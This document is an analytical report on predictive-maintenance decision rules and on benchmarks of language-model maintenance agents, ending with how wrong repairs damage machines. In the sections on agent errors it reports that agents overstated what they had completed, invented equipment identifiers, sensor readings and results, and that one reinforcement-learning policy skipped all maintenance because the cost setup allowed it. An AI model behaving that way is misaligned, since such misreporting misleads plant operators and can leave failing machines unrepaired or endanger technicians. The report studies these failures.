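A threshold derived from costs assumes calibrated probabilities. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that when probabilities are calibrated, choosing the action with the lower expected cost is the best policy on average. Its example is a healthcare facility deciding whether to order a test. Calibrated probabilities also let the user change the costs later without retraining the model.

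Classification software often uses a default threshold of 50%, which isn't based on maintenance costs. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* assigns $25,000 to a missed failure, $5,000 to a correct alert and $500 to a false one. At those prices, acting costs less on average than waiting when the probability of failure exceeds 2.4%. The study searched between 1% and 99% for the threshold with the lowest total cost on its training data, a method that can also compensate for a miscalibrated model. But $500 is a plausible price only for a quick inspection. If an agent has the part replaced after every alert, a false alert costs the same $5,000 as a correct one, and the break-even probability rises to 20%.

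### Repairs that can only be postponed

The 5.6% threshold is based on the assumption that the plant might never have to spend the $4,000 if it waits. That assumption is reasonable when the fault may not exist. But a bearing that is wearing out will eventually need replacing, so waiting only delays the spending.

*Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) derives a rule for such parts. At each decision point, the rule compares replacing the part now with replacing it at the next opportunity. Waiting saves one interval's share of the long-run maintenance cost but risks the extra expense of a breakdown. In the paper's simulation, parts last 225 time units on average and the plant decides every 10 units, so waiting one interval saves roughly 10/225 of the cost of a planned replacement. If a planned replacement costs a tenth as much as a breakdown, the rule is to replace the part once the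 risk of failure in the next interval exceeds about 0.5%. Under a common default threshold, the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a breakdown, the plant would wait until the risk reached 10%. This default performed much worse in the simulation.

The new rule instead tends to replace parts too early, because it doesn't account for the value of waiting several intervals and checking newer predictions.

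A plant could instead tune its threshold on past failures. When tuned on a million simulated life histories, the simple threshold performed as well as the best version of the new rule. With only ten histories, a wide range of thresholds produced exactly the same cost, so there was no way to tell from the data which was best, and the tuned threshold could perform substantially worse than the default.

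### Whether there is time to act

An alert helps only if it leaves enough time for the maintenance work. The P-F interval, short for "potential failure" to "functional failure", is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure itself. According to the RCM Handbook, a guide to reliability-centred maintenance, this interval must be longer than the time between inspections and still leave time to arrange an engineer, spare parts or specialist resources.

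Suppose the pit in the fan's bearing becomes detectable 30 days before the bearing seizes, and the software needs a week of readings before it issues an alert, which leaves 23 days for the repair. The new bearing takes ten days to arrive, and the line stops for maintenance every second Sunday, so the technician may have to wait up to 14 more days. In the worst case, the repair comes 24 days after the alert, one day after the failure. With a six-week lead time, the alert is too late whatever the maintenance schedule, unless the plant has a spare. The alert could still count as a success in a test of the model, because the bearing did fail as predicted.

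Plants rarely know the warning interval this precisely. Reliabilityweb's *The Elusive P-F Curve* points out that the curve assumes a clear indicator and a reasonably consistent warning period, and that deciding what counts as the first sign is the harder part. If the interval for a fault ranges from 5 to 60 days, an agent that plans with an average of 30 will act too late for the fastest failures. A lower alert threshold gives earlier warning but also more false alerts.

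A timely alert lets staff prepare for a repair while the machine is still running. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Imperfect Predictive Maintenance Models in Discrete Manufacturing* (Gutschi, Furian and Voessner, 2023) divides a repair into preparation (noticing the fault, waiting for staff, diagnosing the cause and getting parts) and the repair work itself, including tests. After an unpredicted breakdown, the machine stands still for both. In the paper's simulated line of 15 production steps, typical preparation and repair times each average about four hours, so a missed failure roughly doubles the stoppage compared with a predicted one. In the simulation, perfect predictions for 70% of the suitable components raised yearly output by 5% and cut maintenance labour for major breakdowns by 41%.

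When the team added prediction errors to the simulation, missed failures reduced output more than false alerts did. The simulation's design favours that result. Its false alerts only cause early repairs to components that really are wearing out. Because the plant has unlimited technicians and parts, an unnecessary job also can't delay a necessary one.

### When one job displaces another

A maintenance crew can do only so many jobs a month. In the earlier example with 1,000 machines, only 18 of 67 alerts were correct. If the crew can handle 30 jobs that month and takes them in order of arrival, it will reach about 8 of the 18 failing machines, while the other 10 wait as the crew works on healthy ones.

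A false alert therefore costs more when the crew is busy. Suppose the agent sends the only free technician to a fan with a stated risk of 10% but a true risk of 3%, and another fan with a true risk of 10% is not repaired in time. On average, the plant wastes $2,300 on the first fan and loses $4,000 by not repairing the second, a total of $6,300. If the second fan's true risk were 50%, the loss from not repairing it would be $40,000. Repair time during production stops can also be scarce, since a line that stops every second Sunday may have time for only one long repair.

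Ranking jobs by expected saving is better than taking them in order of arrival, but it gives priority to machines whose risk the model overstates. A wrong probability can therefore do harm even when the error doesn't move it across the repair threshold. A fan with a 30% risk needs a repair either way, but if the model rates it at 60%, it is repaired before a fan correctly rated at 50%.

Routine maintenance is easy to postpone when the crew runs short of time. EPRI's *Preventive Maintenance Task Deferral & Financial Risk Analysis* (2005) notes that staff often seek to postpone maintenance tasks for purely logistical reasons, and that data on the equipment's condition have not always supported the decision. Postponing a task once is usually less risky than permanently lengthening its interval. But an agent that puts every alert ahead of lubrication can postpone the same lubrication task week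 after week, which lengthens the interval without anyone's approval.

Grouping maintenance jobs saves money but can also spread an error from one job to others. In *Branching out*, Koutas and Straub (2026) studied systems that run only when every component works, as on an assembly line, and where several replacements can share the fixed cost of one intervention. In simulations with just two components, their rules cut long-run costs by up to 35% compared with tuned benchmark rules.

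For the fans, suppose that $2,500 of the $4,000 pays for stopping the line. Once the line has stopped for one fan, replacing a neighbour's bearing costs $1,500 plus the $1,000 expected cost of causing a failure, so the threshold for replacing it falls from 5.6% to 2.8%. One false alert can therefore lead the agent to replace the bearings in ten neighbouring fans, each with a predicted failure risk of 3%. Each extra replacement saves $200 on average if that prediction is right, but loses $1,600 on average if the shared model has overstated these risks too and the true figure is 1%.

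Agents can also change their plans too often. *A Survey on Predictive Maintenance for Industry 4.0* (2020) describes software that continuously updates schedules as new predictions arrive. If the fan's predicted risk runs 5%, 6%, 5% and 7% over four days, an agent with a threshold of 5.6% books the job on the second day, cancels it on the third and books it again on the fourth. Each change can move other jobs. A plant can reduce these changes by booking a job at 6% but cancelling it only below, say, 3%, and by freezing the schedule for the next few days.

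Frequent updates also make unnecessary repairs more likely. The agent can revise a booking until the technician starts work, but one high prediction at the wrong moment is enough to get the machine opened. Averaging several predictions reduces random noise but doesn't remove an error that persists. In Koutas and Straub's simulator, prediction errors are correlated over about 50 time units, or five decision intervals, so a prediction made one interval later often repeats the same error.

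### Fixed thresholds, cost-based rules and learned policies

A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to explain and check. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* sends a simulated engine to maintenance when its predicted remaining life is 30 cycles or less. About 35% of the model's predictions were too long, by 16 cycles on average, so an engine predicted to last 31 more cycles would not be sent to maintenance but may have only about 15 left. A threshold of 20 cycles sends fewer engines to maintenance, but the study recommends it as the more conservative choice because the share of missed engines fell to zero. That share could fall only because the study also narrowed its definition of an engine that needs maintenance.

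Cost-based rules calculate the expected cost of each option. Learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and adjusts its behaviour to reduce the total cost. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared a fixed threshold, two learned policies and a planner that searches 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule without failures. Six bearings with real recorded lifetimes shared one crew for 8,000 time steps. A job cost 25 units, and each running bearing cost 1 unit per step. The table shows total costs and average numbers of failures at the lowest and highest failure penalties.

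| Rule | Cost, penalty 100 | Failures | Cost, penalty 10,000 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 231,336 | 0 | 231,336 | 0 |
| Planner | 49,176 | 0 | 49,176 | 0 |
| Learned, deep Q-learning | 8,134 | 6.0 | 66,856 | 5.7 |
| Learned, proximal policy optimization | 15,918 | 5.2 | 54,780 | 1.2 |

The policy with the lowest cost at the small penalty did no maintenance. It ran all six bearings until they failed. Failed bearings added no further cost, because the study's costs include running bearings but not lost production. The policy's total cost of 8,134 is the bearings' combined lifetimes of 7,534 steps plus six penalties of 100. In a factory, a stopped fan would not save money this way.

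Lee and colleagues suspect that the policy neglected maintenance because the learning method gives less weight to distant penalties, and the bearings fail hundreds of steps after the start. This can be only part of the explanation, because the policy seldom serviced a bearing even ten steps before failure, when the penalty still had 90% of its weight. The paper lists other possible causes, such as too little exploration during training. Multiplying the penalty by ten during training hardly helped. Forbidding inaction when a bearing had less than a quarter of its life left reduced failures but usually did not eliminate them, partly because the policy could still service the wrong bearing.

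The fixed threshold's poor result is weak evidence against such rules, because it probably reflects how the study implemented the rule. By the paper's cost formula, a total cost of 231,336 means that the rule serviced a bearing in 7,639 of the 8,000 steps. Servicing each bearing when a quarter of its life remains should take only about 65 jobs and cost nearly as little as the planner's schedule.

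The formula also shows that the planner carried out 49 jobs, while servicing every bearing at the last possible moment would take 48, so the planner left almost no margin. That worked because the study gave all the methods the true remaining lives. If a prediction had been even slightly too long, the planner could have let the bearing fail, whereas a rule that kept a quarter of the life in reserve could have tolerated the error. Lee and colleagues did not test noisy predictions, and they acknowledge that real plants have only those.

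Baranowski and Bauer (2026), in *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty*, also found a large advantage for cost-based scheduling. They simulated five machines over 12 periods, with uncertain usage and remaining life. A schedule that minimized expected cost cost 149 units, compared with 917 for a calendar rule and 1,132 for a threshold on remaining life. But the threshold rule required a trigger probability of 60% and scheduled maintenance in period 8.6 on average, compared with period 2 for the cost-based schedule. They also evaluated the cost-based schedule under the same costs and assumptions they had used to produce it, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

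Koutas and Straub used NASA's simulated jet engines to test rules for ordering spares, with a prediction model that was probably not calibrated. Costs varied more than in their own simulator, but their untuned cost-based rule was still the best or close to the best at every cost ratio. The default threshold had the worst typical result. Tuning either rule on 80 engines made its performance less predictable.

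Learned policies can do better than the one that did no maintenance. *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (2024) describes a policy by Lee and Mitici that used the whole predicted distribution of an aircraft engine's remaining life and achieved significant savings. Results depend heavily on the reward used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems* (2021), one learned policy serviced machines far more often than a first-come, first-served rule and wasted much of their remaining life. Another waited longer and used more of that life. The first-come, first-served rule left a backlog of maintenance at the end of the simulation.

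For a plant with few recorded failures, a simple cost-based rule with a safety margin seems the most defensible choice. *Risk or Replace* (2026) proposes a margin that accounts for uncertainty in both the machine's condition and the model's estimates. The plant can then test the whole chain from prediction to decision by the long-run maintenance cost of the decisions instead of the accuracy of the predictions, as *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) recommends.

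### Accidents that are hard to price

All of these cost calculations need a value for C. For a rare accident that could kill people, many would reject any price, and even with an agreed price, the plant would still have to estimate a very small probability. Suppose a failed fan could cause an explosion in a paint shop, and the plant values the damage at $1 billion. If replacing the bearing costs $5,000, including any ordinary breakdowns the work may cause, and prevents 90% of such accidents, the threshold for replacing it is a risk of 5.6 in a million. The agent should replace the bearing if the risk is one in 100,000, but not if it is one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the threshold, the plant would need about 540,000 machine-periods without an accident.

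An accident that is missing from the simulated scenarios can't affect the schedule, even if the schedule is chosen to limit bad outcomes instead of the average cost. Baranowski and Bauer also tried a schedule that minimized the average cost of the worst tenth of their scenarios, and it moved one job forward by one period.

The usual answer is to set fixed limits that the agent may not exceed to save money. A plant can require a new bearing after a set number of running hours, or a shutdown at a set vibration level, whatever the predicted risk. Maintenance World (2013) similarly advises that extra monitoring can extend the use of a machine with a known defect, but that extending its use is best avoided where a failure would have safety or environmental consequences. The limit has to apply to something the plant can measure directly. Lee and colleagues' planner had an absolute ban on failures,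 but it could enforce the ban only because its predictions were correct.

Fixed limits can also cause failures. Halving a replacement interval from 4,000 to 2,000 hours doubles how often someone opens the machine, and so doubles the number of failures caused by the work itself. Whoever sets the limit still has to weigh those failures against the accidents it prevents, but they can do so once, with expert advice, and the agent can't revisit the decision each time it predicts a low probability of failure.

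## Errors that language-model agents add

Suppose the model correctly predicts that the fan's bearing will fail within fourteen days, and the plant's cost rule correctly calls for a replacement. Fixed-rule software like Novelis's then copies the machine's identifier from the alert into a work order. An agent built on a language model instead looks up the information it needs and writes the work order itself, so it can request the wrong job even when the prediction is correct.

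A language model only produces text. To look up sensor readings, for example, it writes a tool call that names a function and supplies inputs such as a machine's identifier and two dates. Other software runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model then writes another call or its final answer. The software can reject a call that misspells the function's name or omits a date. But if the model supplies the wrong machine's identifier, the call is still valid and returns that machine's readings.

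The table follows the fan through this process, with invented identifiers.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the machine | Supply fan, F-0312 | Exhaust fan, F-0321 |
| Choose the tools | Diagnose the fault, then check the stock of parts | Check the stock before diagnosing the fault |
| Retrieve the data | Readings since the last repair | Readings from before the last repair |
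| Interpret the result | Pitted outer ring | Misaligned shaft |
| Write the instruction | Replace the bearing at the motor's drive end | Replace the bearing at the other end |

Any of these errors can produce a work order that looks correct. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. If the work order has the wrong identifier, a technician opens a healthy exhaust fan, which can be dangerous if nobody expects work there, while the supply fan keeps running towards failure. Once she closes the work order, the alert appears resolved.

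### How often agents complete the task

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on maintenance questions about two air handlers in a data centre and four chillers, which cool water for its air conditioning. Most of the team works at IBM, which sells maintenance software. The agents worked in a simulated environment with 2.3 million stored sensor readings, about 4,200 work orders from 11 years and 53 records of how such machines fail. Only one of the 135 public industrial datasets that the team checked included work orders or other operational context.

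The benchmark has 141 scenarios, which the team wrote with reliability engineers over 18 months. Each consists of a request in ordinary language and a description of what a correct response must contain. Four specialised agents share the work:

- The sensor agent finds machines and retrieves their readings.
- The failure agent matches possible faults to the sensors that could reveal them.
- The time-series agent forecasts readings and detects anomalies.
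- The work-order agent analyses maintenance records by writing and running its own Python code.

Ninety-nine of the scenarios need one of these agents, and 42 need several. The team compared two ways of coordinating them. In the Agent-As-Tool design, a supervising model calls one agent and uses its answer to choose the next step. In Plan-Execute, a model writes the whole plan in advance, a reviewer checks it, and software passes each step to an agent.

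A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored every run on whether the agents completed the task, used the right data and produced the expected kind of result. The team averaged five judgements per run. In an earlier comparison of candidate judges with four human experts on 40 tasks, the team found that Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts more than GPT-4.1 did. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the seven models under test, so some of the runs it scored were its own.

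GPT-4.1 did best under the supervisor, scoring 65% on task completion and 77% on data retrieval. Under Plan-Execute, its completion rate fell to 38%, and no model exceeded 46%. Plan-Execute probably does worse because it fixes the plan before retrieving any data. GPT-4.1 took about six steps per task under the supervisor but fewer than three under Plan-Execute.

The smaller models did better on sensor tasks than on work-order tasks. IBM's Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, completed 15 of 20 sensor tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, completed 12 of the sensor tasks and 7 of the work-order tasks. A plant manager who tested such an agent only by asking about temperatures and vibration could get good answers and wrongly conclude that it was ready to handle work orders.

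Results also depended heavily on the questions. A domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct on 42 further scenarios from a live deployment, but the agents completed four of 15 scenarios (26.7%) about faults in a train's air compressor.

### When the data do not permit an answer

In one AssetOpsBench scenario, the agents are asked to predict Chiller 9's energy consumption for the week of 27 April 2020. They have to find the power sensor and retrieve its history. The readings are 0.0 from 20 to 25 April because the chiller was not running. According to the reference answer, the agents should report this and explain that the data are insufficient for a forecast.

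A forecasting tool might still accept the zeros and return a number. A forecast of zero could look soundly calculated, and a more typical figure would look even more credible. Similarly, if the plant stops the fan for a week, the agent might read the lack of vibration as a sign that the bearing has recovered and cancel a repair that the fan needs.

Agents can't solve this problem by refusing every request that looks difficult, because they have to check the data to tell which requests can be answered. A nearly identical scenario asks for Chiller 9's energy use in the following week, based on data from the week of 27 April. Its reference answer requires the agents to recover from initial errors, adapt a forecasting model to the data and save a forecast.

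Patel and colleagues examined 881 runs under the supervisor design. An automated search for failures outside a standard list found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors, 122 of agents overstating what they had completed, and 110 of confusing or superfluous output. The overstatements made up 23.8% of all the failures this search found and affected at most 14% of the 881 runs. Some tool calls also failed because agents made up the inputs.

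In about 10% of cases the agent failed to ask for clarification. The team therefore let the specialised agents ask the supervisor questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. The supervisor is itself a language model, so this helps only if the missing information is in the request or in data the supervisor can access. If the request mentions only "the noisy fan", the agents need to ask someone in the plant which fan it is.

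More detailed instructions can make an agent's failures harder to see. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, tested an agent that answers maintenance requests by writing Python code, much like the work-order agent in AssetOpsBench. In one experiment they removed most of the agent's prepared analysis functions. With Mistral-Large, the agent could still filter and summarise records, but it failed to complete the task of predicting future work orders, both with the original request and with a hint about the statistical method. With fuller instructions it invented a result instead. For grouping related jobs, however, fuller instructions turned invented output into correct answers.

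With all its functions available, the same agent completed 72% of 36 chiller requests on the first pass with Granite 3.1 and 56% with Mistral-Large. Most failures were easy to notice, such as broken code, badly formatted output or endless repetition, but a few were less visible. In one, Granite missed relevant alerts because its code filtered them wrongly. In another, the request was to recommend a corrective work order if nobody had created one yet, but Mistral-Large failed to check for existing orders and make the recommendation. A similar lapse in a plant could leave a fault without a work order or produce two for the same fault.

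### The right tools in the wrong order

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can combine diagnostic tools. The benchmark has 99 scenarios on bearings, motors, gearboxes, engines and batteries, and 39 tools that load data, predict remaining life, classify faults, compare costs or check safety rules. Each scenario requires three to seven tools, about five on average, and also includes two to four plausible tools that don't fit the task.

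Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest first-attempt success rate, solving 80 of the 99 scenarios (80.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64. The team ran and scored these tests by hand because the command-line program it used to access the models did not work with its automatic scoring system. With five steps per scenario and independent errors, 80.8% would correspond to about 96% success per step.

Most of the remaining failures were orchestration errors, in which the individual calls were correct but the agent made them in the wrong order, ignored a dependency between them or stopped too soon. For example, an agent might calculate the cheapest repair date for the fan before updating the prediction of the fan's remaining life. Every call works, but the date is based on the old prediction. The strongest models rarely made malformed calls, which software can reject automatically.

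The paper reports wrong sequencing in 23% of runs, more than the 19% of scenarios that Opus 4.6 failed. If the figure applies to that model, some runs reached the right answer despite wrong sequencing. The benchmark counts such a run as a success, but the same sequence could give a wrong answer on the next machine.

An agent can also lose data between two correct tool calls. Mistral Medium shortened lists of 100 predictions when it passed them to a tool that calculates their average error, and solved none of the five remaining-life scenarios. It solved all five scenarios on costs and safety rules, so a test limited to those would have made it look dependable.

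Letting an agent review its own work gives mixed results. Zhou and Patel's Granite agent completed 24 of 36 requests after one attempt and 29 when allowed up to five, each informed by the failure of the last. PHMForge compared agents with and without a review loop on 25 scenarios. Of the four models with complete results, three solved one to three more scenarios with the loop, and one solved four fewer. A fifth solved 16 of 20 either way on the types of task it finished. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the loop hurt most models. The samples are too small to establish whether self-review helps.

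A stronger model later in the chain may not correct a weaker one's plan either. Chen and colleagues, whose agents built failure predictors, had GPT-6 Astra carry out plans written by the weaker GPT-6 Luna. Astra removed 44% of the baseline's error when it worked without a plan but only 32% with Luna's plans, about the same as Luna alone. Astra was told to depart from a plan only where it conflicted with the task, so it might have improved the plans if given more freedom. But many multi-agent systems give similar instructions, and the agent that writes the fan's work order may likewise accept a wrong diagnosis from the agent before it.

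### Invented identifiers and readings

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) attributes many of the failures in AssetOpsBench to problems with the data. Agents invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings, miscounted events spread over several documents, and failed to track which machines depend on which. The paper gives examples of these causes but doesn't show how many of the failures each one explains.

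In PHMForge, Li and colleagues found that agents' success rate fell by 21.3 percentage points when they had to find and load the right dataset themselves instead of receiving the data with the question. Finding the right data is even harder in real plants. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru note that maintenance records may call one machine "CH06", "Chiller-6" and "Chiller #6".

The proposed remedy is a knowledge graph, a database that stores machines, sensors, faults and events together with the links between them. To count a chiller's alarms, the language model translates the question into a database query and the database does the counting, so the model doesn't have to read through documents. A query about a machine that doesn't exist should return nothing, whereas a model working from documents might give a plausible number. But the database can't detect that a valid query names the wrong machine.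 If the model queries F-0321 instead of F-0312, it gets accurate data about the exhaust fan.

Most of the reported 17-point gain from adding the graph disappears under AssetOpsBench's original scoring rules. With the graph, GPT-4 passed 82% of 139 AssetOpsBench scenarios under a different scoring method, compared with 65% in the original design. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied the original rules, with a different language model as judge, GPT-4 scored 66.5% for task completion. GPT-4.1 scored 70.8%, compared with 65% in AssetOpsBench. The change of judge could account for some of the remaining gain.

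With the graph, GPT-4.1 scored 51% for retrieving the right data, compared with 77% in the original test, even though the graph should have improved this score. The study attributes the whole gap to scenarios that need a forecasting model, which a database query can't replace, but those scenarios can explain only part of it. By the study's count, at most 35 of the 139 scenarios need such a model. Even if all 35 scored zero, the other 104 would average only about 68%, still below 77%.

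The graph also didn't help until its makers tuned the instructions. The first version passed 55% of the scenarios, fewer than the original design. It described the database to the model incorrectly, so many queries used fields that didn't exist. After two rounds of corrections, the pass rate on the same scenarios reached 83%. A plant with its own database would need similar tuning and should test the result on questions that weren't used in the tuning.

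The study also reports a 99% pass rate without a language model. This version relies on handlers that the researchers wrote for the benchmark's types of question, and 53 of its 139 answers came from handlers that did not query the graph. This result is a good reason to use ordinary software where plant staff ask the same questions repeatedly, but it is little evidence of how well a language model would handle new ones. Both researchers work for the company behind the graph database.

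For machine types missing from the graph, the software lets a language model add the missing faults and sensors to the database and tags these entries to show that the model wrote them. On 88 questions about ten such types, a language-model judge accepted 82% of the answers. Storing the entries saves repeated work but makes errors last. If the model leaves out a common pump fault, every later diagnosis of a pump may overlook it until someone reviews the tagged entries.

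Some answers require a calculation, and retrieving text is a poor substitute. In another PHMForge experiment, Li and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a searchable collection of text with equivalent battery data instead of tools it could run. On 24 battery scenarios worded loosely, as plant operators would word them, average success fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. With more precise wording, it fell from 91.7% to 73.6%, a difference that chance could more easily explain.

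The paper emphasises a steeper fall in remaining-life prediction, from 100% to 20%, but this result rests on five scenarios. With executable tools, the agent solved all five scenarios in each of three runs. With text retrieval, it solved only one scenario in all three runs. If the two methods were equally good, the four scenarios that changed would all change in the same direction one time in eight. It is still plausible that text retrieval does worse, because predicting a battery's remaining life requires a calculation over its discharge cycles, which a text search doesn't perform.

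### Old results and current models

Most of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. The table gives one result from each study, with the model that achieved it.

| Study | Model and release date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Patel | Granite 3.1, December 2024 | Chiller work orders | 72% of 36 requests on the first pass |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Chillers and air handlers | 65% task completion |
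| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The same, with a knowledge graph | 71% task completion |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Combining diagnostic tools | 81% of 99 scenarios |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Building failure predictors | 43% of baseline error removed |

The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and scoring differ. GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old in October 2026, and current models would probably make fewer of the errors described here, especially broken code and malformed calls. The studies are also not fully independent, since Dhaval Patel of IBM is an author of three of them and the knowledge-graph study reuses his benchmark.

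In tests that Chen and colleagues ran in September and October 2026, two leading models, Kimi K3 and Astra, each did worse than the baseline in about 9% of runs, and Luna did so in 21%. The tests involved building predictors, which differs from writing work orders, but the results show that recent models still deliver faulty work.

The gap was larger for models small enough to run on a plant's own computers, which matters where production data must stay on site. Qwen3.6 delivered no working predictor in 29% of its runs and one worse than the baseline in another 28%. Gemma 4 nearly always delivered a working predictor, but a third of its predictors were worse than the baseline. Gemma's failures could be harder to detect because the software still produces predictions.

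The researchers read 100 of Qwen's failed runs and found that about half were progressing too slowly and a third were stuck in loops, mostly because the model never identified how the test software would call its predictor. Of the runs that exceeded the time limit, 45% had never submitted anything for checking.

### From failed tasks to accidents

Many benchmark failures produce no job at all. In one of Granite's failures in Zhou and Patel's test, it returned the location of a file instead of its contents. A benchmark failure rate of 19% therefore doesn't mean that 19% of an agent's jobs would be wrong, let alone cause an accident.

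Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts a month and fails on 190. If 150 of these failures are crashes, loops or unusable output, 40 plausible but wrong work orders remain. If planners and technicians catch 30, ten wrong jobs go ahead, and most of those will waste time and parts without hurting anyone. The other 150 failures can also cause harm, since a crash after a correct alert can leave a failing bearing in place. The 19% failure rate comes from a benchmark, but the other numbers are invented, and a plant would have to measure its own.

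An agent can also pass a benchmark and still recommend the wrong maintenance job. Zhou and Patel counted a request as accomplished if the agent gave a suitable response and called the right functions with the right inputs, so an agent could pass by correctly using a function that made a wrong prediction. One of those functions predicts a chiller's next work order from its past ones. It was right 29.4% of the time for Chiller 9 and 65.4% for Chiller 13. The most common kind of job made up 30.4% of Chiller 9's work orders and 68.3% of Chiller 13's, so guessing that job every time might have worked as well.

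The mix of tasks also differs between benchmarks and plants. Benchmark designers choose scenarios to cover many skills, while a plant may send its agent the same few kinds of alert hundreds of times. If the agent handles those alerts well, its error rate could be far lower than on the benchmark. But if it confuses the supply fan with the exhaust fan, it may repeat the mistake at every alert.

PHMForge also doesn't test whether an agent recognises that no available tool is adequate, because its designers revised or rejected every scenario that a human expert could not solve with the tools provided. The paper says adoption studies typically require an accuracy of about 85% for unsupervised operation and compares its results with that figure, but it cites no such study. A single accuracy threshold also gives a badly formatted report the same weight as a work order for the wrong machine.

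A plant could get a more relevant figure by having the agent draft work orders for past alerts and comparing each draft with what technicians found. It should count wrong machines, wrong faults and missing work orders separately, because their consequences differ. It should also include alerts from stopped machines and broken sensors, where the correct draft may be a request for an inspection.

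## How wrong maintenance decisions damage machines and injure people

A wrong maintenance decision can do physical harm in four ways. Workers may skip a job that a machine needs, introduce a fault while doing a needless job, do the right job on the wrong machine, or work on a machine that is running or could start. A maintenance agent could cause any of these errors, but the best evidence about them comes from aircraft, refineries and an oil platform, where people made the decisions.

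### A needed repair that never happens

Suppose the supply fan never gets its new bearing, because the model missed the fault, the work order listed the wrong fan, or the crew was busy elsewhere. At first the fan moves as much air as before. But each ball that rolls over the pit chips a little more steel from its edge. The chips mix with the grease, and the balls press them into the running surfaces, forming new pits.

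As the damage spreads, the shaft starts to move sideways and friction heats the bearing. Hot grease runs out or hardens, leaving metal rubbing on metal. The cage, a frame that keeps the balls apart, may then break, and the loose balls jam. If the motor keeps driving the shaft, the inner ring can slip on it and cut a groove, so the plant needs a new shaft as well as a bearing. The gap between a motor's rotor and the fixed part around it is often less than a millimetre, so a badly worn bearing can also let the rotor scrape against that part and ruin the windings. A lightly loaded fan may run noisily for months, but a fast one without grease can seize within hours.

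Most seized fans hurt nobody, because the motor's overload protection cuts the current and the line stops. People are at risk if the fan throws off fragments, if the hot bearing ignites dust or solvent vapour, or if the fan was clearing fumes from a room where they work. An emergency repair is also dangerous because the crew has less time to plan it. The skipped job may also be the test of a safety function, in which case staff may not notice a fault until they need that function.

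The failure of a cheap part can damage an expensive machine. In their 1978 study of airline maintenance, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard F. Heap of United Airlines described a jet engine in which 24 bolts held an air seal inside the turbine. Broken bolts stayed trapped in the seal, and mechanics could hear them rattle when they turned the engine slowly. The engine could stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but with four or more, mechanics had to look inside it within 75 hours because a loose seal would cause major damage. An agent that counted only the price of the bolts as the cost of failure would give this inspection a low priority.

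### A needless repair that introduces a fault

A technician who opens a healthy fan to service it can damage it. If she drives a new bearing onto the shaft by hitting the outer ring, the balls dent the running surfaces before the fan runs. Too much grease makes a bearing overheat. If she swaps two of the motor's three supply wires when reconnecting it, the motor runs backwards, and some types of fan still move enough air that nobody notices at first.

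Evidence that maintenance can cause breakdowns goes back to the Second World War. In July 1943, only about 20 of the about 40 Liberator aircraft in two British squadrons in Northern Ireland were ready to fly at any time. Ignizio (2010), in *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness*, recounts how the geneticist C. H. Waddington and his colleagues looked for the reason. They plotted unscheduled repairs against flying hours since the last scheduled inspection. These inspections took place every 50 hours, according to STLE's *Sometimes less is better*.

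Repairs jumped after each inspection, then fell to about six in each ten-hour interval and showed no sign of rising again before the next inspection. If the inspections had worked as intended, repairs would have been rarest just after an inspection and more common as the next one approached. Waddington concluded that the inspections were "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

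Aircraft ageing can't explain this pattern, because the count restarted with every inspection. It is less clear how much of the jump came from mechanics' mistakes. Mechanics may also postpone fixing small faults they find during an inspection, and crews may look harder for defects in a plane that has just returned from one. Both would add repairs even if the inspection damaged nothing.

Ignizio also writes that the fleet's effective size grew by more than 60% after the air force adopted the team's recommendations, which included longer intervals and clearer instructions. An official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), gives a similar figure but a different cause. In three of the five months of a trial, a squadron of Whitley aircraft beat its previous best flying effort per aircraft by 61%. The history credits this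 largely to better planning of flights, since the squadron changed little about its maintenance except to keep the mechanics fully busy. The plot of repairs is still evidence that fewer inspections make aircraft more reliable, but the growth in effective fleet size is not if Ignizio means the same gain.

Nowlan and Heap found a more general reason to doubt routine overhauls. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains that their patterns show how the conditional probability of failure changes with age. This is the chance that an item which has survived so far will fail in the next interval. The shares refer to types of aircraft component.

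| Pattern | Chance of failure as the item ages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low, then rising sharply | 4% |
| B | Constant or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| C | Gradually rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then quickly reaching a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant | 14% |
| F | High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% |

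Only the first three patterns, which cover 11% of the items, offer a possible reason to replace a part because of its age. With pattern E, a new part is no more reliable than the old one, so replacement risks a botched job for no benefit. With pattern F, replacement is worse, because it swaps a part that has survived its riskiest period for one that has not. Nowlan and Heap concluded that this is why scheduled overhauls often raised the failure rate of complex equipment.

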